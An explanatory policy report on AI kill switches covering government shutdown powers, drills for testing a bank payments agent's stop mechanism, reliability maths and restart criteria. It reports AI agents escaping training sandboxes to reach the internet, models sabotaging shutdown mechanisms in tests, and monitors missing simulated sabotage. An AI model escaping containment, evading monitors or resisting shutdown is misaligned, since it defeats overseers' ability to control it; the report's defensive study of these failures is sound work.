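California nearly adopted a similar duty two years earlier. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047, the "full shutdown" bill, on 29 September 2024. Its cost threshold, $100 million of computing power, was almost the same as the one in Lieu's bill. Newsom objected that size and cost are a poor guide to danger because a smaller, specialised model can be just as harmful. His objection also applies to Lieu's bill, although that bill's yearly updates would let officials add smaller models.

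The bills differ most in who decides on a shutdown. S.B. 1047 put the duty on the developer, which also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Lieu's bill also lets a public official order one. That official's agency must consider infrastructure when it writes the general rules, but the emergency provisions don't mention infrastructure. An official could therefore shut down a model that runs part of a power grid without having to consider the effect on the grid. Adding the same requirement to the emergency provisions would be an easy amendment.

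The general rules could reduce this danger by letting officials ask for something milder than a shutdown. Homeland Security would have to consider making companies build graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. But it could decide not to require them.

A second federal proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would direct NIST to publish standards and best practices for securing agents, but it would not give anyone the power to stop a system. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 3 September, and Common Dreams describes the guidelines as voluntary. They might help the bank write its own procedure, but they wouldn't help an official who faces a developer that refuses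 to act.

### Powers in South Korea, Vietnam and the EU

Three jurisdictions, including South Korea and Vietnam, already give public authorities powers over running systems. South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of an intelligent information service at the authorities' request. Perez counts this provision among the seven binding stop requirements he found worldwide, although it is worded as a request. Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence lets the authorities suspend systems, and firms have their own duty to act after a serious incident. In both countries, an authority can act even if the firm denies the danger.

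The EU's AI Act works mainly by controlling what companies may sell. If a national authority finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act's rules, it can order the operator under Article 79 to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling copies that customers already use. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can request similar measures under Article 93, and it can fine a provider that ignores the request.

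This procedure suits a product with a lasting defect, such as a recruitment tool that discriminates, but it is slow for a fault in progress. An authority can set a deadline shorter than 15 working days, but if it allowed the full 15, the faulty payments agent would lose 3.6 million euros before the deadline passed. A country could sensibly use a Korean-style request in an emergency and a European-style investigation to decide whether the product should ever come back.

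None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey fully covers how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume. Lieu's draft would improve on them by requiring the developer to preserve the model and its data but, like them, it does not cover resuming operation.

### Arguments for public authority

The people a faulty model harms may have no contract with anyone who could stop it. If an agent attacks a hospital, the hospital can defend its own network, as Hugging Face did, but it can't make the developer turn the agent off, so the agent can go on to attack other hospitals.

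Developers also have a conflict of interest, even when they act in good faith. Anthropic had recently filed to go public when the government asked it to withdraw its newest product. A company in that position will look hard for reasons to think a jailbreak is minor. It may be right, as Anthropic seems to have been about the Amazon technique, but nobody should have to rely on its word.

Even a conscientious developer can't see everything. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports on the automated monitoring that Anthropic uses to detect sabotage by its own models. In a test with 40 simulated attacks, each repeated ten times, the monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only 8 every time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found further weaknesses, some of which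 Anthropic has fixed. The lack of a report from a developer is therefore poor evidence that nothing is wrong, although these attacks were specially designed and don't show how often monitoring fails in ordinary use.

Governments need more than voluntary cooperation, which lasts only as long as the company agrees that there is a danger. OpenAI delayed a model when the government asked, and Anthropic cut off the telecommunications company. But on 12 June Anthropic didn't agree that there was a danger, and officials who believed that they faced an emergency used the most readily available law.

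The government's power to order a stop is less controversial in principle than the June episode suggests. The sponsors of Rep. Ted Lieu's bill want the government to have "clear authority and process", in his office's words. Days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, and that this power should come with protection against political favouritism.

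### Arguments against it

**Political misuse.** The June order followed a long dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by labelling it a supply-chain risk. The Defense Secretary celebrated the new export controls as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials complain that Anthropic failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and say that everyone regarded it as a bad actor.

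None of this proves retaliation. One official said the government singled out Anthropic because no other model had reached Mythos's level. The government also lifted the controls within three weeks. But if the government publishes no reasons, an outsider can't tell a sincere security decision from a punishment. In either case, other companies learn not to quarrel with the White House.

Competitors could misuse the power too. Officials received the complaint about Fable 5 from Amazon and several other companies. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from hurting the company. The next complaint might come from a direct rival, which would benefit if a competing product disappeared for a month.

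One risk is that officials order a stop without enough technical expertise. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials first insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, which many security experts believe no developer knows how to build. The government later accepted a classifier that blocks one technique almost every time. This suggests that officials first asked for the impossible, or at least had not consulted people who would know. The remedy is to consult such experts earlier. CAISI can test safeguards itself and is part of the department that issued the order. Lieu's bill would give the decision to Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce Secretary but would not need a technical test.

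**Disruption.** Anthropic says it had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) describes the loss as unprecedented and jarring for developers, although Anthropic's older models kept working. A stop in 2028, after companies had spent two years building hospitals' and banks' systems on one model, would do far more damage. The order removed a danger, but it also took Mythos 5 away for two weeks from organisations that were using it to defend their networks.

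The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes the worry furthest. The claim in its title is exaggerated, but a mechanism that can turn off a model for every customer at once is an obvious target for a hostile state. That is a reason to secure the mechanism as carefully as the model. It is a weaker reason not to have one, because large developers can already turn off their own models, as Anthropic did in an evening.

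Semafor warns that capable models may copy themselves across the internet, conceal their motives or disable a switch, and reports that models have already tried all three. Foreign models are a more ordinary limit on a government's power to order a stop. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests, comes from a Chinese developer that Washington has no authority over. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it also can't withdraw the copies on other people's computers.

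A national stop is most useful when the dangerous ability exists only on servers within the government's reach. It would have helped most against a true universal jailbreak of Mythos 5, but was nearly useless against a technique that worked on widely available models. Perez would extend the government's reach with an emergency power over infrastructure that would let an authority order a cloud company to cut off an agent whose developer is abroad or unknown. Lieu's draft would allow such an order only if the cloud company itself met the bill's thresholds.

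### Limits on the power

Most of these objections concern the way a government uses its authority, and a statute can limit that.

| Safeguard | June directive | Lieu's draft | A better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | All foreign nationals, and in practice everyone | "Proportionate" action | The mildest measure that contains the danger, after considering essential services |
| Reasons | No details of the threat | A report to Congress, with no deadline | Written reasons to the company with the order, and a public summary within a week |
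| Expiry | Ended when the government chose | None | Seven days, renewable on fresh evidence |
| Prompt review | Negotiation | Five days within the agency, then a court with no deadline | A judge's decision within seven days, with affected customers able to take part |

If officials fear that written reasons would teach attackers how to repeat a jailbreak, they could give the technical details to the company and the judge in confidence and publish only the kind of danger, the tests performed and the measure chosen. The company needs the details to repair the flaw.

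A stop order needs an expiry date because evidence changes quickly after a stop. Suppose officials see a 10% chance that a jailbreak has unlocked a model's full hacking ability, which would cause $200 million of harm a day. Withdrawing the model costs its users $10 million a day. A stop is justified if the probability is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%, so this one is. A week later, tests have lowered the estimate to 1%. The stop now prevents an expected $2 million of harm a day and still costs $10 million. Under an open-ended order, nobody has to review the new estimate, and an official who lifts the order takes a personal risk that she can avoid by leaving it in place.

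An expiry date could let a harmful model return because somebody missed a deadline or a court was slow. Seven days should be enough for CAISI to run a first round of tests, and the law could let a judge extend the order for a few days if those tests are unfinished. It could also let the government renew the order as often as the evidence supports. If the tests showed that the jailbreak had unlocked the model, the probability would be close to 100%, and the government could renew the order with a one-page document.

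## Testing whether the switch works

An order to stop an AI system has no effect if the switch fails, whoever gives it. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent found a gap in its training sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it 3 minutes later. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

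The monitoring worked, but the automatic stop failed and people then hesitated. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Ten days before the incident, Axios had reported that OpenAI expects its responders to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If that rule covered this run, as it probably did, the stop came about two hours late. A drill with the automatic stop turned off might have shown beforehand that staff were unsure what to do.

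### Five tests, in order

The hypothetical bank should start with tests that can't interrupt its payments, so that it doesn't have to halt the live agent to find a mistyped setting.

| Test | What the bank does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component check | Tries a cancelled key; feeds made-up data to each alarm | Each part works by itself | The parts work together, or anyone responds |
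| Simulation | Stops a copy of the agent that makes dummy payments | The whole sequence works on the copy | The live system has the same permissions, load and connections |
| Tabletop exercise | Officers, clerks and the vendor talk through an invented fault | People know the rules and agree on who acts | The switch works, or people act quickly under pressure |
| Unannounced drill | Plants false payments during a normal shift | How long people really take to notice and decide | The stop itself works, because the drill ends just before it |
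| Planned live stop | Halts the real agent for an hour | The stop and the fallback work on the live system | How people respond to a surprise |

QGTM's *Kill-Switch Fire Drill* (2026), a record from a trading project, lists 19 automated tests, all of which passed in a total of 0.87 seconds. One checked that each level of daily loss triggered the right restriction. Despite the title, this was a component check, since nobody had to notice a problem, make a decision or log in. Such checks are still worth running every day because they take almost no time.

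A simulation can include faults that would be too expensive to stage for real, such as an agent that sends every payment to the wrong account. The bank should also replace the agent's model with a program written to get around the stop by retrying repeatedly, switching to the urgent-transfer portal and using a sub-agent's key. Stopping a cooperative agent does little to show that the bank could stop one that resists. The Berkeley guidance that Stanford Law School criticises cites evidence that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 tests.

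The tabletop exercise is best at finding gaps in authority. In a useful scenario for the bank, the automatic stop has failed, the duty officer's login doesn't work and the vendor insists its model is fine. If the participants disagree about who acts next, the written procedure needs correcting. OpenAI holds such exercises, in which teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to a spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

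For the unannounced drill, the bank can plant payments that have no matching invoice and go to an account it owns, so no money is lost. An observer watches the login records and phones the duty officer when she opens the stop screen, so that she doesn't stop the live system. If she stops it before the call reaches her, the drill becomes a live test and costs the bank about 1,500 euros. The few people who know about the drill need a code word to signal a real fault that occurs during it.

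The planned live stop should take place on an ordinary working morning, when an hour's halt costs about 750 euros, compared with 4,000 on the last working day of the month. Stopping the agent at midnight would cost even less, but there would be no payments in the queue, so the test couldn't show whether the queue freezes.

### Pass marks for the payments agent

| Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | The officer or her deputy acknowledges an alarm within 10 minutes of the first wrong payment |
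| Time to decide | She throttles or stops the agent within 2 minutes of that; if she throttles it, she makes a final decision within 10 more |
| Time to execute | No payment leaves more than 20 seconds after the command to stop |
| Continuing activity | No successful calls to the vendor's model after 2 minutes; no agent or sub-agent running after 10 minutes, or after the 6 a.m. batch next day |
| Queued work | Every payment has a status within 5 minutes; a dummy payment left in the queue overnight is still there in the morning |
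| Logs | The record has no gaps, and the copy of the agent's memory opens on another computer |
| Fallback capacity | Two clerks make the first urgent payment within 30 minutes and 30 more in the next half hour, with no duplicates |
| People and access | The officer and her deputy each answer within 5 minutes and can open the stop screen with their own login |

These pass criteria follow the specification for the stop. The system should fail the test if it misses any one of them, because a three-second stop is no use if the second agent still pays its suppliers at 6 a.m.

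The bank should judge shutdown times by the slowest result, not the average. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions that helps the system cope with heavy traffic. If a stored permission is equally likely to have any amount of time left, up to 35 seconds, only one test in seven would take longer than 30 seconds. A few quick results would therefore make the system look faster than it is.

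Testers can also easily measure the wrong thing. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a research program may keep running after Control Room withdraws its permission, although it can't get any more output from the model. The bank's testers should therefore check the program as well as the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. A tester who checked only the grid connection would have wrongly concluded that the data centres had stopped.

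Queued work can also cause trouble after the test. In one outage at OpenAI, a circuit breaker paused the software that assigns computing capacity to models, but other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and temporarily took several of the systems that run the models out of service. The bank's testers should therefore keep watching until payments are flowing normally again.

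### How the test interval affects reliability

A kill switch sits idle most of the time, so a fault in it can stay hidden until the next test or the next emergency. Engineers have a standard way to estimate this risk for equipment such as emergency valves. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK's workplace safety regulator, takes the formula from IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that depend on electronics:

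average chance of failure when needed = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because a fault that arises between two tests does so, on average, halfway through the interval, and then disables the switch for the remaining half. Suppose the bank's switch develops 0.2 undetected failures a year, or one every five years. Yearly tests give 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2, or 10%. Quarterly tests give 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or 2.5%. Lundteigen and Rausand note in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that the result is also the average share of time that the safeguard is out of action, here about 36 days a year with yearly tests and 9 with quarterly ones.

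The formula assumes that the failure rate is constant, that each test finds every fault and that repairs are quick. It also assumes that emergencies are rare, which in HSE's version means at most one a year and at most two per test. Finally, it assumes that emergencies are no more likely when the switch is broken than when it works. A hacker who disables the switch before hijacking the agent would violate that assumption.

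The fuller formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) account for repair time. If the bank takes two weeks to repair the switch and lets the agent run in the meantime, the 2.5% rises to about 3.3%. The bank can avoid this increase by keeping the agent off until the switch works.

Incomplete tests make a much bigger difference. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, describes test coverage, the share of dangerous faults that a test can find, as something engineers often misunderstand or overlook. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime* gives a version of the formula that includes it. Suppose the bank's quarterly test can find only 80% of faults, and the bank keeps the switch for five years without ever testing it more thoroughly:

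(0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 2) + (0.2 × 0.2 × 5 ÷ 2) = 2% + 10% = 12%

The first part covers faults that the test can find, and the second covers those that build up undetected for five years. The total is higher than the 10% that a perfect yearly test would give, and running the incomplete test every week would still leave it above 10%. Adding one complete test a year cuts the second part to 2% and the total to 4%. The bank should therefore stop the live agent every quarter and make one of the four tests much fuller, with active sub-agents, a call to the vendor's emergency number and an overnight check.

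The formula also fits software less well than valves. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains that this kind of average is aimed mainly at hardware. Software doesn't wear out, and a software switch usually breaks because somebody has changed something. If the bank makes 20 relevant changes a year and one in a hundred breaks the switch, the failure rate is 0.2 a year. The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess until the bank has a few years of its own test records.

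### What a run of clean drills proves

Suppose instead that the bank has run 60 drills and the switch has worked every time. The switch could still fail, but the bank can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the chance of failure. After n drills without a failure, the 95% upper bound is about 3 ÷ n, so for 60 drills it is about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%.

The rule comes from finding the highest failure rate at which the switch would still have a 5% chance of passing every drill. If the chance of failure in each drill is p, the chance of passing all 60 is (1 − p)⁶⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 4.9%.

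This calculation treats the drills as independent and the chance of failure as constant, so it applies only to a switch that stays the same. At four drills a year, 60 would take 15 years, and the bank will have replaced most of its software by then. After one year without a failed drill, the upper bound on the chance of failure is 53% (the shortcut is inaccurate for so few drills). The bank could run 60 simulations in a day, but the 5% bound would then apply only to the simulated copy.

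Neither calculation covers a failure that the drills never represent. Suppose the bank always tests the switch when the second agent has no payments scheduled. The switch passes all 60 drills but would fail every time if payments were scheduled. If a tenth of real faults happen while payments are scheduled, the switch will fail in at least 10% of emergencies, twice the supposed upper bound. The coverage formula doesn't help either, because nobody can include a fault in the 20% that the test misses unless they suspect that such faults exist. TechTarget recommends drills with distinct failure scenarios, which is a better use of the bank's time than repeating one scenario 60 times.

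### How tests mislead

Announced drills make response times look better than they are. If the bank announces a drill for ten o'clock on Tuesday, the duty officer will be at her desk with the stop screen open. She might take 30 seconds then but 5 minutes at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and in a real fault the extra 4.5 minutes would cost 2,250 euros. If the agent runs at night and on weekends, some drills have to take place then, including some when the regular officer is on holiday.

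Replaying an old incident can similarly make a detection system look better than it is. OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but the people who designed that monitoring had already learned from the breach what to look for. A fairer test would use an attack the designers hadn't seen.

A test copy often lacks the permissions of the real agent. If the copy can't use the urgent-transfer portal, cancelling its credentials will appear to stop everything, and nobody will learn that the portal still accepts the live agent's requests. A test copy may also be too small to reveal failures that occur at full scale. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes OpenAI's account of a December 2024 outage in which a new monitoring service made every server run operations that used more resources in larger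 clusters. The load knocked out the control software in most of the company's large clusters. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) calls such overload an extremely common cause of incidents. The servers could continue their ordinary work largely without the control software, so a stop command that depended on it might have failed while the programs kept running.

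A drill that stops only the main agent gives false comfort because it doesn't show whether the sub-agents have stopped too. Stanford Law School warns that "killing the parent does not recall the children." The bank should begin its fuller test with a sub-agent that has its own key and a dummy payment scheduled for 6 a.m. the next day, and somebody should check the account at 6:05 to see whether the payment went through.

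### Changes that require a retest

A test result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test, and even a routine change afterwards can break something. Two other outages at OpenAI happened this way. OpenAI traced one to a daily operating-system update that restarted a network service and cut the affected servers off from the network. In the other, maintenance by an infrastructure provider accidentally removed network routes that OpenAI relied on. Neither outage involved a kill switch, but similar faults could disconnect the bank's switch from its payment system.

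| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| The agent gains a tool, a credential or a sub-agent | Component check and simulation before use, then a live stop |
| The bank alters the payment system, portal or queue | The same |
| The vendor changes the model | Simulation, including attempts to get around the stop |
| The risk department changes an alarm or threshold | Component check with both old and made-up payments |
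| A new officer, phone system or vendor contract | Call everyone on the list and have each person open the stop screen |
| An operating-system update or a supplier's network maintenance | Component check the same day |

Adding a supplier or rewording a payment notice needs no retest. The bank won't always hear about a supplier's maintenance, which is another reason to run the component checks every day. The bank can save money by grouping larger, non-urgent changes just before a quarterly live stop.

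### The risk of testing and of not testing

Live tests delay payments, but an untested switch may fail when the bank needs it. Suppose the bank has one fault a year and that, if the switch fails, staff take two and a half hours to improvise a stop, as OpenAI's did. The extra loss is about 75,000 euros. With a complete test that halts payments for an hour, the average yearly costs are:

| Live tests a year | Chance that the switch fails | Expected loss from failure | Disruption from tests | Total |
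|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7,500 euros | 750 euros | 8,250 euros |
| 2 | 5% | 3,750 euros | 1,500 euros | 5,250 euros |
| 4 | 2.5% | 1,875 euros | 3,000 euros | 4,875 euros |
| 12 | 0.8% | 625 euros | 9,000 euros | 9,625 euros |

Quarterly tests are the cheapest by a small margin. The table leaves out staff time, and if that comes to more than about 190 euros per test, two tests a year would cost less. Monthly live tests are clearly excessive for this agent, but they might be sensible at a firm like Knight Capital, where two and a half hours at its average rate of loss would have cost 1.5 billion dollars.

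The test can also cause a fault if, for example, an engineer leaves the switch in test mode or forgets to reconnect the alarms. Every live test should therefore end with a component check of the switch.

If stopping the system could injure somebody, the organisation should test the switch where the risk is lower. For example, a hospital can stop an AI system that adjusts medication for one patient, with a nurse at the bedside. It should test the complete stop when the ward is empty or the system is already down for maintenance, not when the ward is full. If even these tests seem too dangerous, the fallback is probably inadequate, and an emergency stop would be more dangerous still. The hospital should repair the fallback before it relies on the switch.

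### Published tests and outside verification

Few shutdown drills or audits of AI systems from 2025 and 2026 are public. QGTM's record gives results, but only for a component check, and it doesn't show that the trading system used AI. OpenAI has published its 35-second maximum, but CIOL notes that the company hasn't disclosed independent test results, how often it has used Control Room or how many false alerts led to a stop. METR's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring was an outside test of detection, not of the stop. Most organisations may have nothing to publish, because few of ISACA's respondents reported a regularly tested shutdown process.

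Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report on a weak switch would help an attacker. An organisation could still publish the type of test, the date, the slowest shutdown time and whether the system passed, without explaining how to defeat the switch.

Outsiders should verify the switch because the engineers who built it are likely to test the failures they already had in mind, and the manager of a profitable agent has little reason to schedule an awkward drill. Vendors' claims need checking for the same reasons. According to Axios, Salesforce's MuleSoft promises that its Agent Kill Switch works "even if the agent tries to evade it", and a buyer should ask for a demonstration on the buyer's own system.

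Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that six members of the US House proposed independent security audits of the developers of the most powerful models, conducted by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Stan reports that California's governor has ordered officials to advance a kill switch for such models and check regularly that it works. Perez goes further, proposing a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where a stop is possible, and an enforceable right for independent evaluators to access the evidence. A security audit may not include a timed stop, so a law that relies on audits should explicitly require one.

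Outside testers have weaknesses too. They see the system for only a few days, they may depend on the client for their next contract, and giving them access to the switch creates another way to misuse it. For the payments agent, the bank's own audit department is probably independent enough. The auditors should choose the scenario and date of each unannounced drill and confirm the result from the receiving banks' records instead of the duty officer's screen. For a system that could injure the public, an outside tester should run the fuller test each year and report directly to the board.

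## Reversing a stop and restarting the system

After a stop, the bank has to repair the effects of payments the agent has already made, decide whether the agent may run again, and restore the service. It should handle these tasks separately because they have different deadlines. Clerks can't wait for engineers to find the cause of the fault before trying to recover lost money, and recovering the money is no reason to restart the agent.

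### Repairing completed actions

Suppose the bank stops the agent about 12 minutes after the fault begins, when 12 wrong payments have gone out. Seven paid an invoice twice and five went to the wrong account. The bank's options for dealing with any action depend on whether the action is reversible, compensable or irreversible.

| Type | Meaning | Examples from the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The bank can restore the earlier position in full | A wrong payment still in the frozen queue; an unpaid invoice that the agent marked as paid |
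| Compensable | The bank can't undo the action but can make up for it with money | A payment that a stranger has received and spent; a late fee that an unpaid supplier incurred |
| Irreversible | Neither a correction nor money restores what somebody lost | A supplier's confidential records sent to a competitor; the only copy of a contract, deleted |

An action can become harder to reverse while the bank is still investigating. Money sent to a stranger's account may be gone within two days. The rules for euro transfers give a bank ten banking days to recall a duplicate payment or one sent through a technical error, and the receiving bank may need its customer's consent to return the money. The clerks should therefore start recalling the five misdirected payments within the hour. The seven duplicates can wait until the next day, because a regular supplier can deduct the extra money from the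 next invoice. The bank should pay the five suppliers who are still owed the misdirected money by hand, without waiting for the recalls.

A careless repair can do more damage than the original fault. A program that recalled every payment from those 12 minutes would also recall money from about 108 suppliers whom the agent had paid correctly. Clerks should check each recall against the original invoice, and the agent should not be involved.

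When harm can't be reversed, the bank can only tell the people affected and help them limit the consequences. It should also remove the agent's ability to do the same thing again. For example, if an agent that pays invoices sent out confidential records, the bank should remove its ability to send attachments, which it doesn't need for paying invoices.

### Restart criteria

AI laws rarely specify when a stopped system may resume, so the bank has to write its own criteria. It requires all five of the following.

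| Criterion | Evidence for the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Cause identified or bounded | Engineers reproduce the wrong payments from the saved copy, or show which payments the fault can affect and block those |
| Correction tested | In simulation, the corrected agent processes the invoices from the faulty period and a normal day's invoices without an error |
| Evidence preserved | Somebody outside the payments team can open the logs and the copy of the agent's memory |
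| Affected parties told | The bank has contacted every supplier with a wrong, missing or late payment, the vendor and, where the law requires it, the regulator |
| Switch re-armed and retested | Every new credential is on the register, the alarms are connected and the stop works in simulation |

The first criterion lets engineers bound a fault without explaining it, because they may never learn why a language model misread an invoice. They may still find that all 12 wrong payments went to suppliers who had recently changed their bank details. The bank could then restart the agent for all other suppliers, who receive 510 of its 600 payments an hour.

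Bounding a fault is weaker evidence than knowing its cause. If a quarter of wrong payments went to suppliers whose accounts had not changed, the chance that all 12 observed would involve changed accounts is 0.75¹², or about 3%. That is low enough to justify a cautious restart, but with only four wrong payments the chance would be 32%.

The switch needs a new test because using it changes the system. The stop cancels the agent's credentials, and if an engineer issues new ones without adding them to the register, the next stop will not cancel them.

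### Who approves the restart

The duty officer who ordered the stop knows what she saw, but she may not be able to judge whether the correction works. The head of payments understands the business best but also loses most from a long halt, so she has a reason to accept a weak explanation. The bank's risk department has no payment targets to meet, but it depends on engineers to explain the fault. A regulator would be more independent, but *Regulating AI Agents* argues that governing agents takes deep technical expertise that governments currently struggle to provide.

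After a confirmed fault, the head of payments should apply for the restart and the risk department should decide whether to approve it. An engineer who didn't write the correction checks the tests. The duty officer reads the application and can record an objection, because she may notice that the explanation doesn't fit what happened on her shift.

The risk department has four working hours after receiving complete evidence to decide whether to restart the agent. If it misses that deadline, the decision passes to the chief risk officer and the agent stays off. Four hours of disruption cost about 3,000 euros, as much as six minutes of the original fault.

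Restarting the system should require a regulator's approval if the regulator ordered the stop or if a second failure could injure the public. For a system that handles supplier payments, requiring approval would mainly add delay.

### A shorter route after a needless stop

Duffus and May warn that a kill switch is useless in practice if managers won't disable a failing system because critical work would stop with it. They recommend a tested fallback to keep that work going. A quick restart also helps because it shortens the interruption.

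Suppose a fault would cost 30,000 euros if the officer let the agent run for another hour. If a needless stop costs 1,500 euros, she should halt the agent once a fault is at least 5% likely. If restarting takes a two-day approval that raises the cost of a needless stop to 12,000 euros, the threshold rises to 40%.

The bank therefore needs a shorter procedure for false alarms, to be used when somebody can explain the alarm and a check of recent payments finds nothing wrong. For example, late invoice records might set off the invoice alarm, which by itself means an 8.3% chance of a fault. Clerks compare 20 payments from before the stop with the original invoices and find no errors. This check would miss a fault affecting 10% of payments only 12% of the time, so the chance of a fault drops to about 1%. The duty officer and the on-call engineer can then restart the agent together, after a component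 check of the switch. The comparison takes four clerks ten minutes, and a half-hour stop costs about 375 euros in total.

Checking 20 payments is not enough if both the invoice alarm and the account alarm sounded. In that case, the chance of a fault is 89% before the check, and finding no errors in 20 payments lowers it only to about 50%. Finding none in 60 lowers it to between 1% and 2%, and the same four clerks can check that many in half an hour.

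If nobody can explain the alarm, the risk department should decide whether to restart, even when the sample is clean. The system may have a fault that the comparison can't detect, such as paying genuine invoices 60 days early. The head of payments shouldn't be able to rule that a stop was unnecessary, for the same reason that she can't approve a restart.

### Restarting by the clock or on conditions

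US stock exchanges restart trading on a fixed schedule after a halt. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, a circuit breaker halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Neither 15-minute halt applies in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Nobody has to explain the fall or repair anything before the market reopens. The 7% circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020.

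A timed trading halt can work because the exchange isn't broken, and traders can use the pause to read the news and check their orders. But a pause doesn't always help. China introduced timed halts in January 2016 and suspended them within the first week of trading. On 7 January the market reopened after a 15-minute halt and within minutes fell far enough to close for the day. Critics argued that the rule had encouraged people to sell before the next halt locked them in.

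Aviation regulators set conditions rather than a fixed date for returning the Boeing 737 MAX to service. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and lifted the order in November 2020. Boeing had to change the flight-control software so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one. The aircraft also needed wiring changes, pilots needed new training, and airlines had to fly each stored aircraft without passengers before putting it back into service. The wiring problem played no known part in the crashes and was discovered only during the grounding. With a fixed date, the aircraft might have returned to service before anyone found the problem.

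The FAA also kept control of the approval. It had previously let Boeing handle some of the certification of new aircraft on its behalf, but it issued the airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft itself. In December 2019 it told Boeing that the company's timetable for returning the aircraft to service was unrealistic.

A short, fixed pause suits a suspected fault because a quick check will often show whether the fault is real. But the bank shouldn't copy the exchange's automatic restart, because an alarm is some evidence that the agent is broken, while a falling market is poor evidence that the exchange is. The bank can limit the pause to 30 minutes, by the end of which the officer must either use the shorter route or treat the fault as confirmed.

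After a confirmed fault, the system should restart only when set conditions are met. An agent that misdirects 10% of its payments at noon will still do so at 12:15 unless somebody corrects it.

Some pauses combine a fixed time with conditions. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNN's report *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The six-week minimum prevents the company from ending the pause after a few days, but Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is satisfactory. Its chief executive said no safety incident had prompted the delay.

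### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice set its own conditions for a restart in 2026, both times after halting model development rather than a service in use. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer-facing products continued during the earlier pause, so these cases provide little evidence about the disruption a deployer would face.

The earlier pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release. Staff had also suspended research tasks in which models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. They decided task by task what could safely resume, and gave priority to safety research when moving work to more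 secure systems.

OpenAI waited longer to restart its largest planned training run. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says the run restarted on 28 August, after the company had put new safety and security requirements in place, and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It is sensible for any organisation to hold its riskiest work to a higher standard before restarting it.

Twenty-three days after that restart, an agent reached an outside chatbot from its training sandbox, and the automatic stop failed. The August conditions had evidently not revealed a gap in the network filtering or a fault in the stop.

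OpenAI set more demanding conditions for restarting in September. It had teams of agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

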